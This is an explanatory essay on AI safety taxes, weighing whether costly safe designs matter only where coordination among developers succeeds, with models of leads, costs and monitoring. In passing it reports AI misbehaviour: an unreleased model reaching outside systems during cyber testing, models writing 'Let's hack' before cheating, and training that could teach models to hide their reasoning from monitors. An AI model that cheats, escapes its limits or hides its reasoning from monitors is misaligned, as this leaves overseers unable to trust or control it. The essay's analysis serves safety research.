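# Whether costly AI safety designs matter mainly where coordination already succeeds

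## What makes a safety design costly, and why would using it take coordination?

A safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost of a safe AI system over the cheapest unsafe system that does the same work. A tax of 100% doubles the cost, and a tax of 900% makes it ten times as high. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, came up with the idea, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term.

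The safety tax matters because AI companies compete. They are racing to build general agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to reach goals, and some researchers fear that agents more capable than people would escape human control. Several of those researchers have proposed other ways of building AI that would be safer but might also be slower, more expensive or less capable. A safe design is competitive if its safety tax is low enough that competing developers would adopt it voluntarily, and costly if the tax is too high for that. How high a tax developers will accept depends on how intense the competition is. A costly design needs coordination, meaning any arrangement by which developers or governments accept a burden that each would avoid if acting alone.

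### What the tax consists of

A safer design can take more money, developer time and computing, and it can perform worse, according to LessWrong's glossary entry *Alignment Tax*. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay. Leike measures lost performance as extra computing. If the safer model needs T% more computing to match the unsafe model's score, the tax is T%. Having the model answer every question twice and keeping the better answer doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%.

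A lost ability can't be converted into a computing cost if no amount of computing restores it. A system that may only answer questions cannot run an errand, for example, so a person has to. Human labour is therefore part of the tax too, and it adds more to the tax as AI gets cheaper, as Christiano points out in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. If an AI system does a job for $1 and a person checks the result for another $1, the tax is 100%. If the AI's part falls to 10 cents and the checker still costs $1, the tax rises to 1,000%.

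Some safety work makes a product better. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and people on average preferred the answers of its smallest version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Leike's example of safety work that may have hurt a product is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals spread more widely, though he grants that other differences between the products could explain it. Because customers can easily switch between such models, he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive.

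A design can also have a small disadvantage in one respect and a large one in another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* estimates that training leading systems to hold human values would add little cost and sacrifice almost no performance, but would probably take longer to get working than other proposals.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, formalises lost performance, but not delay or labour. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of numbers inside a model. One direction makes the model safer, and some subspace carries an ability that developers want to keep. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto that subspace, which is cos²θ for a direction of unit length at an angle θ to the subspace. The rate ranges from 0, when the safety direction is at right angles to the subspace and the ability is unaffected,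 to 1, when the direction lies wholly inside the subspace.

A high safety tax can add little to total costs if it applies to a small share of them. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research at a cost of 1% of what the next AI system costs to develop. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost to 11%. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* raises a similar possibility for ordinary use. Developers already send different tasks to different models, so they might reserve the expensive, safe system for risky tasks. If those made up 2% of the work, a 900% tax on them would be an 18% tax overall. This approach would save nothing if risk were spread evenly across tasks.

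### Two designs and their costs

A non-agentic design is built to predict, explain or answer, not to pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model generates causal theories that would explain the data. A neural network takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over those theories. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. Bengio and colleagues argue that the network has no reason to acquire goals, because training doesn't reward it for the effects of its answers on the world.

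The first expense is preparing the training data. Most text on the internet records what somebody claimed, and a model that learns to continue such text learns to imitate the people who wrote it. Developers of a Scientist AI would first have to relabel the text, so that "AI will never surpass humans" becomes a record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for this step but no completed algorithm.

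The long-term plan is to train a model from scratch, because an existing model may already have picked up human drives. Developers would also give up reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, a standard way of teaching a model to carry out new tasks. Getting the probabilities exactly right may take a very large amount of computing power, and with less, developers would get an approximation.

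Running the system adds further costs. For a hard question, it can generate explanatory statements, estimate how likely each is to be true, and average over them, so one answer takes many steps of computation. A safety check withholds answers whose forecast harm is too high. The system keeps no memory between queries, and people carry out any experiments it proposes. Bengio and colleagues would also use it as a guardrail that checks every action another AI agent proposes, and they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. If equal ability means roughly equal running cost, the guardrail alone would add about 100% to the cost of running the agent. *AI Safety* (2026) surrounds the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which would also cost money.

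The designers expect to save on data, which would offset some of these costs. The rules of Go fit on a page, and although playing Go well takes a large network, that network can practise on games generated from the rules. The designers think that much of science works the same way, so a system with good theories could make its own training examples. It is unknown whether the saving outweighs the costs, and the extra cost of a finished Scientist AI could be modest or enormous. As of 2025, the designers knew of no one who had tried these inference methods at the scale of frontier AI. In July 2026 LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA and described it as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

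A different proposal is to build systems that developers can formally prove safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. They want proof because testing finds only the failures testers look for. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

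Most of this burden comes before the system does any work. Somebody has to specify what counts as harm, which nobody knows how to do in general, and build a world model that covers every relevant effect of the system. The model should err on the side of caution where it is uncertain, so it will also rule out some harmless actions and make the system less capable. Running the system might add little to the burden, though. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a proof is much harder to find than to check. They would have a powerful AI find the proofs and a few hundred lines of human-written code check them, and that code could remember the proofs it had already checked. Dalrymple and colleagues believe that such systems could stay competitive with systems that carry no guarantee, but researchers have yet to build the necessary components for anything as open-ended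 as a general AI agent.

### Christiano's model

Christiano rates a system by its efficiency and its safety. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do the task divided by the cost of this one. The safety tax is 1/efficiency − 1, so a system at 90% efficiency has a tax of about 11%, and one at 10% efficiency has a tax of 900%. Safety is the share of the system's output that the user can expect to keep, while the rest goes to any other goals the system pursues. In the simplest version, output is proportional to efficiency, and the user gets efficiency × safety.

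If a safe system has an efficiency of 0.5 and a safety of 1, and an unsafe one has an efficiency of 1 and a safety of 0.7 (illustrative numbers), the safe system leaves its user with 0.5 and the unsafe one with 0.7. A user who cares about returns picks the unsafe system, and 0.3 of the output goes to ends that no user chose. Christiano adds that some people would pick it because they share the values it pursues or because someone who does is paying them.

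A productivity advantage compounds because owners can reinvest what their systems earn. Christiano says that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average growth or with the return on other investments. He does not show his calculation, but one possible reconstruction assumes ordinary yearly rates of about 3.5% for growth and 7% for investments. Ten times those rates, compounded continuously for ten years, gives exp(3.5) ≈ 33 and exp(7) ≈ 1,100, close to his range. Compounding once a year gives only about 20 and 202.

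The rest of the world also grows over the decade, and subtracting its growth leaves factors of about 23 and 545. An unsafe sector that began with a thousandth of the world's capital would then hold about 2% of it after a decade at the lower rate, and about 35% at the higher. By the same calculation, a 10% productivity advantage gives a relative gain of only 4% to 7% over the decade.

The weak point is the assumption that a tenfold productivity advantage produces a tenfold growth rate, which is true only if owners reinvest everything and nothing else runs short. But even if the advantage only tripled the growth rate, relative influence would double or quadruple in ten years.

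Technical and social solutions can therefore substitute for each other. If safe systems are as efficient as unsafe ones, users have little reason to choose the unsafe ones, and society can coordinate badly without disaster. If nobody invests in unsafe systems, the size of the efficiency gap doesn't matter. Between these extremes, a wider gap makes coordination harder because the temptation to defect grows, there is less time to respond, and fewer defectors can do serious damage. Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one. This is a personal judgement, and it also underlies his advice on which research to do.

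### A tax that changes with capability

The safety tax can differ from one stage of a technology to the next, which a single percentage doesn't show. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as a function of capability, defined as how much people must have invested in safety, relative to capability, to avert the danger at each level. Some problems need solving only once. For example, engineers worked out error-correcting codes for noisy signals and have applied them with very little effort ever since. In computer security, however, each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes for attack, so defenders have to keep developing new defenses.

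Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology to start near zero, while the technology is too weak to do harm, to peak while researchers are still working out how to make it safe, and then to settle at some long-run level. He thinks the difficulty of coordinating depends on how high the peak is, how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts, and where the tax settles, in roughly that order of importance. A tax that never passed 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage. If safety ever required a thousand times the investment in capability, meeting that requirement would take very serious coordination.

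The average safety tax can be very misleading. Of two technologies that each pass through ten stages of equal cost, one could have a tax of 20% at every stage, and the other a tax of 2% at nine stages and 182% at the tenth. Both average 20%. An informal understanding among developers that holds for taxes up to 25% would hold through every stage of the first technology but fail at the tenth stage of the second. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax for AI peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, that is, somewhat more capable than people. A high but short peak might still be bearable, since people may accept a one-off sacrifice that they would refuse to make permanently.

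### Forms of coordination, and three kinds of rule

The least demanding form of coordination is an informal norm. Christiano expects engineers to prefer projects they see as good for humanity, which would make hiring a little harder for unsafe projects and leave safe methods a little better developed. He thinks this could make up for safe methods being slightly less efficient.

A careful leading developer can use a safer but less efficient system without anyone else's agreement by spending its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, on safety. If AI progress were so fast that the decisive work took a week, a system ten times less efficient would need ten weeks, and the leader would finish first only if its rivals were more than nine weeks behind. The leader also has to absorb the whole loss of efficiency itself and stay ahead until somebody finds a safe method that is also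 efficient.

National law binds every developer in a country, including careless ones. If unsafe systems are only modestly more efficient than safe ones, Christiano thinks it might be enough for the countries where AI runs most efficiently to act, and that their rules would need to make unsafe projects only very slightly harder to run. A treaty requires the most coordination, because governments must bind themselves as well as their companies and trust each other to comply. Christiano would be surprised if international coordination could block unsafe systems that were many times more efficient than safe ones, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that global coordination is the only way out of the race to build agents.

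A law or treaty could impose a halt, a cap or a design requirement on AI developers. A halt stops the development of more capable AI for a set time or until certain conditions are met. No company bears a safety tax under a halt, because none is training a more capable system. A cap limits computing power or capability, and companies may build agents as they like up to that limit. A design requirement allows developers to build or use AI above some level only in a specified safer way. A company may then go past that level with something like Scientist AI, and it bears the safety tax for doing so.

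In practice, a design requirement can become a halt. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of any system above some threshold of risk or capability to have to demonstrate that it is safe, with quantitative guarantees. A developer with such guarantees could go ahead, but until someone has them, the rule stops everyone. This is partly why people object that a government able to force costly designs on developers could simply stop them instead.

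## What exactly does the objection claim?

The objection is that research into costly designs has little value whether or not developers and governments manage to coordinate. It has four premises:

1. Competing developers do not adopt a costly design unless someone makes them.
2. The rule that makes them has to bind every developer who could otherwise overtake.
3. A regime able to impose that rule could also stop development.
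4. Where a regime can stop development, a costly design adds little.

If all four claims are true, costly designs add little anywhere. Nobody would use them without coordination, and any coordination strong enough to get them used would make them unnecessary. This four-step version is a reconstruction. Several writers have argued for parts of it, but no published text appears to state all of it.

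The first premise almost follows from the definition of a costly design, but people can be wrong about which designs are costly. Scientist AI, for example, might turn out to be competitive. And a developer with a long lead might use a costly design voluntarily.

The second premise concerns only developers who could overtake, and how soon they could do so depends on the tax. Suppose a law requires the four leading companies to use the safe design but doesn't cover a fifth, which is a year behind. If the tax is 100% and consists entirely of extra development time, the four advance at half speed and the fifth catches up after two years. With a tax of 900%, it catches up in about 13 months.

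### Is coordination a single scale?

There is a simple argument that a regime able to require a design could also stop development. To enforce the requirement, the regime must be able to find and shut down a developer that refuses to comply. If it can do that to any developer, it seems able to do it to all.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts design requirements as one way of slowing AI down, because they can end up halting development. AI safety researcher David Krueger goes further in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* and claims that stopping is the easier policy.

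The premise holds if coordination can be measured on a single scale and a halt takes no more of it than a design requirement does. Suppose a halt takes 6 units of coordination and a design requirement takes 7. Any group of governments that can impose the requirement can then also impose a halt. If the requirement instead takes 5 units and the halt takes 8, governments with 6 or 7 units can require a safer design but can't stop development, so a costly design might be the best protection they have.

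Coordination may vary along more than one scale. One group of governments might have excellent inspectors but want the benefits of AI too much to agree to a halt, while another might agree to a halt but be unable to check how a company trained its model. Similarly, a city that enforces a speed limit can take any one driver off the road, but it probably couldn't ban driving, because most drivers tolerate the limit and would fight a ban.

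Being able to stop is also different from choosing to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, separates the two in its plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which could eventually lead to a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues for "building the brakes", so that humanity can hold back if stronger evidence of danger appears.

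A regime that could stop AI development might not do so. Its members might think the benefits of more capable AI outweigh the risks, or they might halt for two years and then resume. In either case AI would keep advancing, and its design would still matter. The objection therefore holds only if the regime would stop development and keep it stopped for as long as it had no safe way to continue.

### "Only" and "mainly"

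The claim that costly designs matter *only* where coordination succeeds is much stronger than the claim that they matter *mainly* there. Suppose a costly design would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if a binding rule required it, and by 2 points otherwise, perhaps because a careful leader might use it. If a binding rule is 25% likely, the design adds 5 points on average through futures with a rule and 1.5 points through futures without one. About 77% of its value depends on the rule, so "mainly" is right and "only" is wrong. If a binding rule is only 5% likely, the two contributions are 1 point and 1.9 points, and even "mainly" is wrong. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

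Neither version implies that costly designs are worthless. Lifeboats are worth carrying even though they matter only when ships sink. The conclusion that costly designs add little also depends on the objection's fourth premise, that they add little even where coordination succeeds.

That premise matters more if coordination is likely. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) questions the common view that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. Grace points out that some of the people supposedly trapped in the arms race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If she is right, governments and companies might well coordinate, and it would matter a great deal whether a costly design would be useful to them once they had done so.

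### Where the premises come from

The argument over whether safe AI has to be costly goes back at least a decade, to an online exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai doubted that alignment would be free, because an aligned system would be more complex than an unaligned one and so cost more to design, code, maintain and secure. For example, if a human controller sits at the core of a system, attackers can target the controller. Dai thought efficient aligned AI almost certainly could exist but would take far more resources to build than unaligned AI, for many messy reasons.

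Christiano replied that nobody had shown whether the extra work would be 1,000%, 10% or 0.1%. He wanted to know how it would grow as AI projects got bigger. If safety work grows in proportion to the rest of the project, the tax stays the same. If it grows more slowly, the tax shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work equals the square root of the work on the rest of the project. A project with 100 units of other work then needs 10 units of safety work, a 10% tax, while one with a million units needs 1,000, a 0.1% tax. Christiano guessed that safety work does grow more slowly, though he found both possibilities quite plausible.

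Dai also objected that a developer could combine two techniques into something with no efficient safe version, even if researchers had an efficient safe version of each. Christiano planned to make techniques safe one at a time and then work on the combinations developers were most likely to use.

Christiano gave two reasons for doing this research. It had a reasonable chance of succeeding even if coordination failed, and convincing evidence that the problem was hard could help persuade AI researchers to coordinate. A costly design wouldn't help if coordination failed, because competing developers wouldn't use it. Research on costly designs could still help persuade researchers to coordinate, since repeated failure to reduce the added cost would be evidence that safety is expensive.

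Dai later came closer to the objection. He noted that some safety researchers were looking for partial solutions that would make a difference only if the world coordinated better than it does. He also noticed that the unpublished governance papers he had seen assumed safe, competitive AI was affordable, while technical researchers increasingly doubted it. He asked who was working on the coordination, but didn't conclude that the partial solutions were worthless.

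Other researchers made competitiveness a test that a safety proposal has to pass. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) rates each proposal on alignment and on two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. For example, Hubinger thinks that a system trained to imitate people answering questions might compete at general decision-making but not at fine motor control. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) applies a similar test to non-agentic designs, which fail if other AI systems would easily outcompete them.

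Hubinger's test supports only part of the objection. His overview leaves out global coordination not to build advanced AI, which he treats as a separate approach, so a proposal that fails the test could still be useful under such coordination. He also lists several ways a safe system could reduce risk, and some of them, such as showing others how to build safe AI or assisting with alignment research, don't require the system to win in the market.

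In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) describes safety from extinction as a common good, which gives developers an economic reason to underinvest in it. He imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all of them outside the company. He also expects some safety costs to become enormous. For example, an organization may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system left to itself might decide in milliseconds.

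Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and be sure of getting an aligned system. He thinks much of the cost comes from finding out whether the system is safe. He also doesn't think alignment would be enough. He argues that if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, existing laws and norms would probably fail, because people would exploit flaws they can't exploit now. If AI systems obeyed their developers, power would be extremely concentrated, and if they obeyed their users, the result might be close to anarchy. He concludes that people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

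The premise that a costly design adds little once development can be stopped has received less attention. In online debates about AI governance, some people have argued that a competent global government could prevent anyone from building general AI, and so would hardly need a technical solution. Others reply that governance and alignment will both be far from perfect, and that each will have to make up for the other's failures.

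### The mirror-image objection

A similar objection applies to technical safety work as a whole. If governments learn to control dangerous technologies before dangerous AI arrives, they will prevent unsafe AI without needing a technical solution. If they never learn, some later technology will cause a catastrophe even if AI doesn't, so on this view technical work can only delay catastrophe. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, accepts that technical work only postpones the need for global coordination, but still considers it very valuable because governments might learn to coordinate during the delay, and AI might help them do so.

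He gave a rough model of this in his exchange with Dai. P₁ is the probability that the world coordinates before AI arrives that would be catastrophic without a technical solution, and P₂ is the probability that it coordinates before the next dangerous technology. If there were no later danger, solving the technical problem would be worth 1 − P₁, because it would help whenever coordination came too late for AI. If there is a later danger, the solution helps only when coordination comes too late for AI but in time for the next technology, so it is worth P₂ − P₁.

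The later danger therefore reduces the value of technical work to a fraction (P₂ − P₁)/(1 − P₁) of what it would otherwise be. This fraction is the probability that a world that failed to coordinate before AI will coordinate before the next danger. Christiano thinks it is at least one half. For example, if P₁ is 10% and P₂ is 55%, the value falls from 90 percentage points to 45. Dai thought one half was much too high. If the fraction were a tenth, P₂ would be 19% and only 9 points would remain.

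Dai also doubted that AI would make coordination so much easier. Safe AI systems might have to wait while people worked out what they wanted. Unsafe systems could gain an advantage by moving ahead, so they would have no reason to join a pact to wait.

Christiano's reply works for competitive designs but not for costly ones. In his model, a technical solution has value only in futures where dangerous AI arrives before coordination does, and in those futures competing developers wouldn't use a costly design. Where coordination comes first, a technical solution has no value, which is an extreme version of the objection's fourth premise. Christiano was more cautious when he discussed the essay with readers. He said it wasn't clear that a single agency controlling all the dangerous technology could be stable without significant progress on controlling AI.

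### What would refute each premise

The objection assumes that competitors adopt costly designs only when compelled to. A leading developer would refute this by choosing a design with a tax of 100% or more while its rivals were close behind. A design that turned out cheaper than expected wouldn't refute the premise, but the objection wouldn't apply to it. Nor would the objection apply to a design that customers preferred, as people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that buyers are often willing to give up some capability for reliability. If buyers valued Scientist AI's reliability enough, developers might adopt it without being compelled to.

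The premise that a rule must bind everyone who could overtake the companies under it would be false if a narrower rule gave lasting protection. For example, those companies might use their safe systems to defend against an unsafe rival, even after the rival became more capable.

The premise that a regime able to require a design could also stop development would be false if some governments could enforce the requirement but could not agree on a halt or keep one in force. Other technologies offer indirect evidence against the premise, since many states require expensive safety features in cars and aircraft but could hardly ban either.

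The last premise would be false if a regime with the power to stop development did much better with a costly design than without one. That could happen if halts tend to break down after a few years, or if governments would agree to a halt only when they saw a safe way to end it.

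## Can costly designs be used without a rule that binds every developer?

A developer could use a costly design voluntarily if it is far enough ahead to keep its lead despite the delay, if it needs the design for only a small part of its work, or if its main rivals informally agree to accept the same burden. Any of these would count against the premise that competitors use costly designs only when forced to. A long lead would also weaken the premise that a rule has to bind every developer who could overtake the leaders, because a rule that binds only the leaders works for as long as they stay ahead.

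### How long a leader can afford to be slow

Suppose a leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival and both are progressing at the same speed. The leader then switches to a design with a tax of t, all of it extra time, so its speed falls to 1/(1 + t) of what it was. After T months the rival has made T months' worth of progress, while the leader has its head start plus T/(1 + t). The rival draws level when the two are equal, which gives

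T = L(1 + t)/t

If the leader is four months ahead, the rival catches up after 44 months with a 10% tax, 8 months with a 100% tax, and about 4.4 months with a 900% tax. A leader that stopped work altogether would stay ahead for four months, so using the costly design at a 900% tax is barely different from pausing alone.

Before the rival catches up, the leader makes as much progress as used to take L/t months. With a four-month lead, that is 40 months' worth at a 10% tax, four months' worth at 100%, and less than two weeks' worth at 900%. A lone leader can therefore use a very costly design only for a short piece of work that settles something important, such as finding a way to make AI safe at a lower tax. The nine-week lead in Christiano's example follows from the same formula.

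If the tax varies with capability, as Cotton-Barratt expects, the leader stays ahead until its accumulated delays add up to L. A four-month lead would cover a 900% tax on work that normally takes 13 days, provided the tax was near zero before and after. But the leader would need to know when the peak had arrived and not use up its lead before then.

A leader may also progress faster than its rivals. If it would be k times as fast without the tax, a rival that is L months behind catches up after L/(1 − k/(1 + t)) months, where t is the tax as a fraction, and never catches up if k is at least 1 + t. For example, a leader that is 50% faster, with a four-month lead and a 100% tax, stays ahead for 16 months. To stay ahead indefinitely, it would have to be at least twice as fast, or ten times as fast if the tax were 900%. Rivals can catch up sooner by copying the leader's methods or training their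 own models on its output.

### How long are the leads?

No public figure measures L directly, but several approximate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since it lost the lead in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

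If each of these figures were a true lead, the formula would give the following times until a rival caught up:

| Figure used as the lead | Tax of 10% | Tax of 100% | Tax of 900% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time on top) | 77 weeks | 14 weeks | 7.8 weeks |
| 4 months (closed over open models) | 44 months | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| 7 months (American over Chinese models) | 77 months | 14 months | 7.8 months |

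The seven-week figure measures how long a model stays on top, which can differ from how far ahead its developer is. It can be too high, because two equally advanced companies that took turns releasing models would each hold first place for weeks at a time without either having a lead. It can also be too low, because a company can displace its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o3 comes just before OpenAI's o3-pro. All these figures also depend on release dates, and companies work with new models for some time before releasing them.

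The four-month figure compares closed and open developers as groups, but the leader's nearest rival is probably another closed company. It also measures how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open model, while the formula requires the time a rival will take to reach the leader's present position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows the difference on another index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points and the pace of the frontier at 14 points a year. At that pace, open developers would need about seven months to make up the gap.

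The tests may also be misleading. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That figure relies on private tests, and the people running them may use outside companies to host the open models. If those companies run the models badly, the private tests exaggerate the gap.

A reasonable guess is that the leading company is a few weeks or months ahead of the next one, and that American companies together are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. A single company could then use a safety design that made development take 10% longer and stay ahead for a year or more, but a design that doubled development time would lose it the lead within months. An American law that bound only American companies would protect their lead for longer without a worldwide rule, though still only temporarily. With the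 average gap of seven months, they could use a design that doubled development time and stay ahead of Chinese companies for about 14 months.

A careful developer also has to be in the lead when AI becomes dangerous. The lead changes so often that the leader at that point could easily be a company with no interest in slowing down.

### How rivals respond

The formula assumes that rivals carry on as before when the leader slows down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rivals that respond. Each developer divides its spending between performance, which improves its position against the others, and safety, which lowers the probability of a disaster. The parameter θ determines how quickly safety becomes more expensive as performance rises. The paper then calculates Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no developer would do better by changing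 only its own.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper by one of its authors, describes a model in which developers spend money on safety even without a rule, and how much they spend depends on the competition. In the model, safety tends to be highest when one developer can produce performance far more cheaply than the rest. It is lower when developers are evenly matched, and it can be especially low when one has a small cost advantage, because the others may then cut safety to catch up. But a leader that adopts a costly design raises its own cost of performance, so it gives up some of the advantage that makes developers in the model safer.

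Cheaper computing would make a slow design easier to afford, but in the model its effect on safety depends on returns to scale. Suppose identical developers all double their spending on both safety and performance. If safety rises relative to performance, cheaper computing makes AI safer. But if more capable systems are so hard to secure that safety falls behind, cheaper computing makes AI more dangerous, and raising its price would improve safety. The paper treats this second case as another way of putting the argument for slowing AI down.

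Subsidies are similarly unreliable. A big enough subsidy to one developer can raise safety to any level, because it removes the competition. A modest one can backfire even if it goes to a safety-conscious developer, because its competitor may take more risks to keep up. The safety-conscious developer wouldn't respond that way if the competitor got the subsidy instead. But subsidising the safety-conscious developer is usually better if the competitor believes there is almost no danger, since that competitor would spend little on safety anyway. According to the paper, attaching conditions would probably work better, such as offering a discount on computing to developers that pass a safety audit. Such a discount could offset part of the extra cost of a costly design without compelling anyone to use it.

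The model supports the objection's general view of competition but not the strict claim that competitors accept costs only when compelled. Its predictions depend on θ, which is unknown for real AI systems. In the model, developers can also adjust safety spending by small amounts, whereas a company can't adopt a tenth of a design like Scientist AI, which has to be trained from scratch. The model is therefore a better guide to how much testing and monitoring companies will do than to which kind of system they will build.

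### Paying the tax on a few tasks

In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen proposes that developers reserve expensive systems for risky tasks. He thinks that less than 1% of tasks carry a risk of catastrophe. The extra money could buy more checking while the agent works, or a separate, more heavily vetted model built to be transparent.

If a safe agent costs a hundred times as much and handles 0.1% of the work, it adds 99 × 0.1%, or about 10%, to the total cost, as Gooen says. But if it handles 1% of the work, it adds 99%, nearly doubling the total. Gooen's range of "less than 1%" therefore includes cost increases that many companies might accept and others that few would.

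These percentages have to be shares of cost, not of tasks. Gooen's examples of critical work include long jobs, such as developing new AI models and migrating a large company's database. If dangerous tasks take ten times as much computing as average ones, 0.1% of tasks is about 1% of the computing, and the total cost nearly doubles again.

It is also unclear whether anyone can identify the dangerous tasks in advance. Suppose 0.1% of actions are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would send about 1.1% of all actions to the expensive agent, and more than nine in ten of those would be harmless. The overall tax would be about 108%. If the filter flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, the tax would fall to about 19%, so the cost depends mainly on how often the filter flags harmless actions.

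In the comments on the proposal, a reader mentioned the classifiers that companies already use to detect risky requests. Gooen replied that these mainly refuse questions such as how to make a bomb. He has in mind tasks where a mistake would do great damage, such as work on a live database, above all one belonging to a nuclear weapons programme. Such tasks are fairly easy to recognise from the outside. People can also arrange work so that the dangerous part is small, as companies do when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else submit a request.

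Sorting tasks by what people assign works less well against an agent that does something nobody asked for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened the isolation and permissions on its research systems after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. Sorting tasks would not prevent an action like that. The cheap agents must also be unable to do the dangerous work themselves, so the company has to secure everything that only the expensive agents are supposed to have.

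Concentrating the tax also doesn't reduce the cost of developing a safe system. Somebody would have to train a Scientist AI whether it handled all of a company's work or a thousandth of it. A nonprofit such as LawZero could cover that cost and offer the finished system to companies for their riskiest work. Gooen expects that if robust agents were sold today at a hundred times the usual price, customers would use them for some of their most important tasks.

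OpenAI already concentrates a costly safeguard on one kind of use. It monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have the model use tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Tool use is a much broader category than catastrophic risk, but it's easy to detect because the system has to call the tool. OpenAI gives no percentage, so we can't tell whether the cost is high enough to count against the premise that companies adopt costly designs only when forced to.

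### Readable reasoning as a voluntary cost

Much of that monitoring relies on AI models writing down their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, neural networks that pass each piece of text upwards through a stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only when the model writes something and then reads it. Any long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through written text, called the chain of thought. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing. A second AI system can also read it and flag warning signs, such as the phrase "Let's hack", which models have written when they were about to cheat.

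Korbak and colleagues included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, writing as individuals rather than for their employers. They warned that readable reasoning might not last. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the text drift away from ordinary English, and training that rewards good-looking reasoning might teach models to hide their intentions. New architectures might let models reason without writing anything. The group asked developers to agree on ways to measure readability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

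These requests are mild. A developer whose new architecture lacks readable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed" and then record the decision. One that sees readability decline during training might return to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues didn't ask developers for a firm promise to keep reasoning readable, partly because it could prevent them from using better safety methods that train the reasoning directly.

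Even a mild norm can be burdensome to follow. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared how easy models of different sizes were to monitor at the same level of ability. The largest was trained with about a hundred times as much computing as the smallest. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and more of its reasoning appears in the text. However, it needs more computing each time it runs and performs slightly worse. The paper calls both drawbacks the "monitorability tax" but gives no single percentage for it. The researchers also trained each model only once, tested ability only on mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra time users would wait.

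Developers can reserve some of this extra computing for suspicious cases. The researchers found that they could learn more by asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", and reading the reasoning it wrote in response. A developer would need to do this only when it wanted a closer look.

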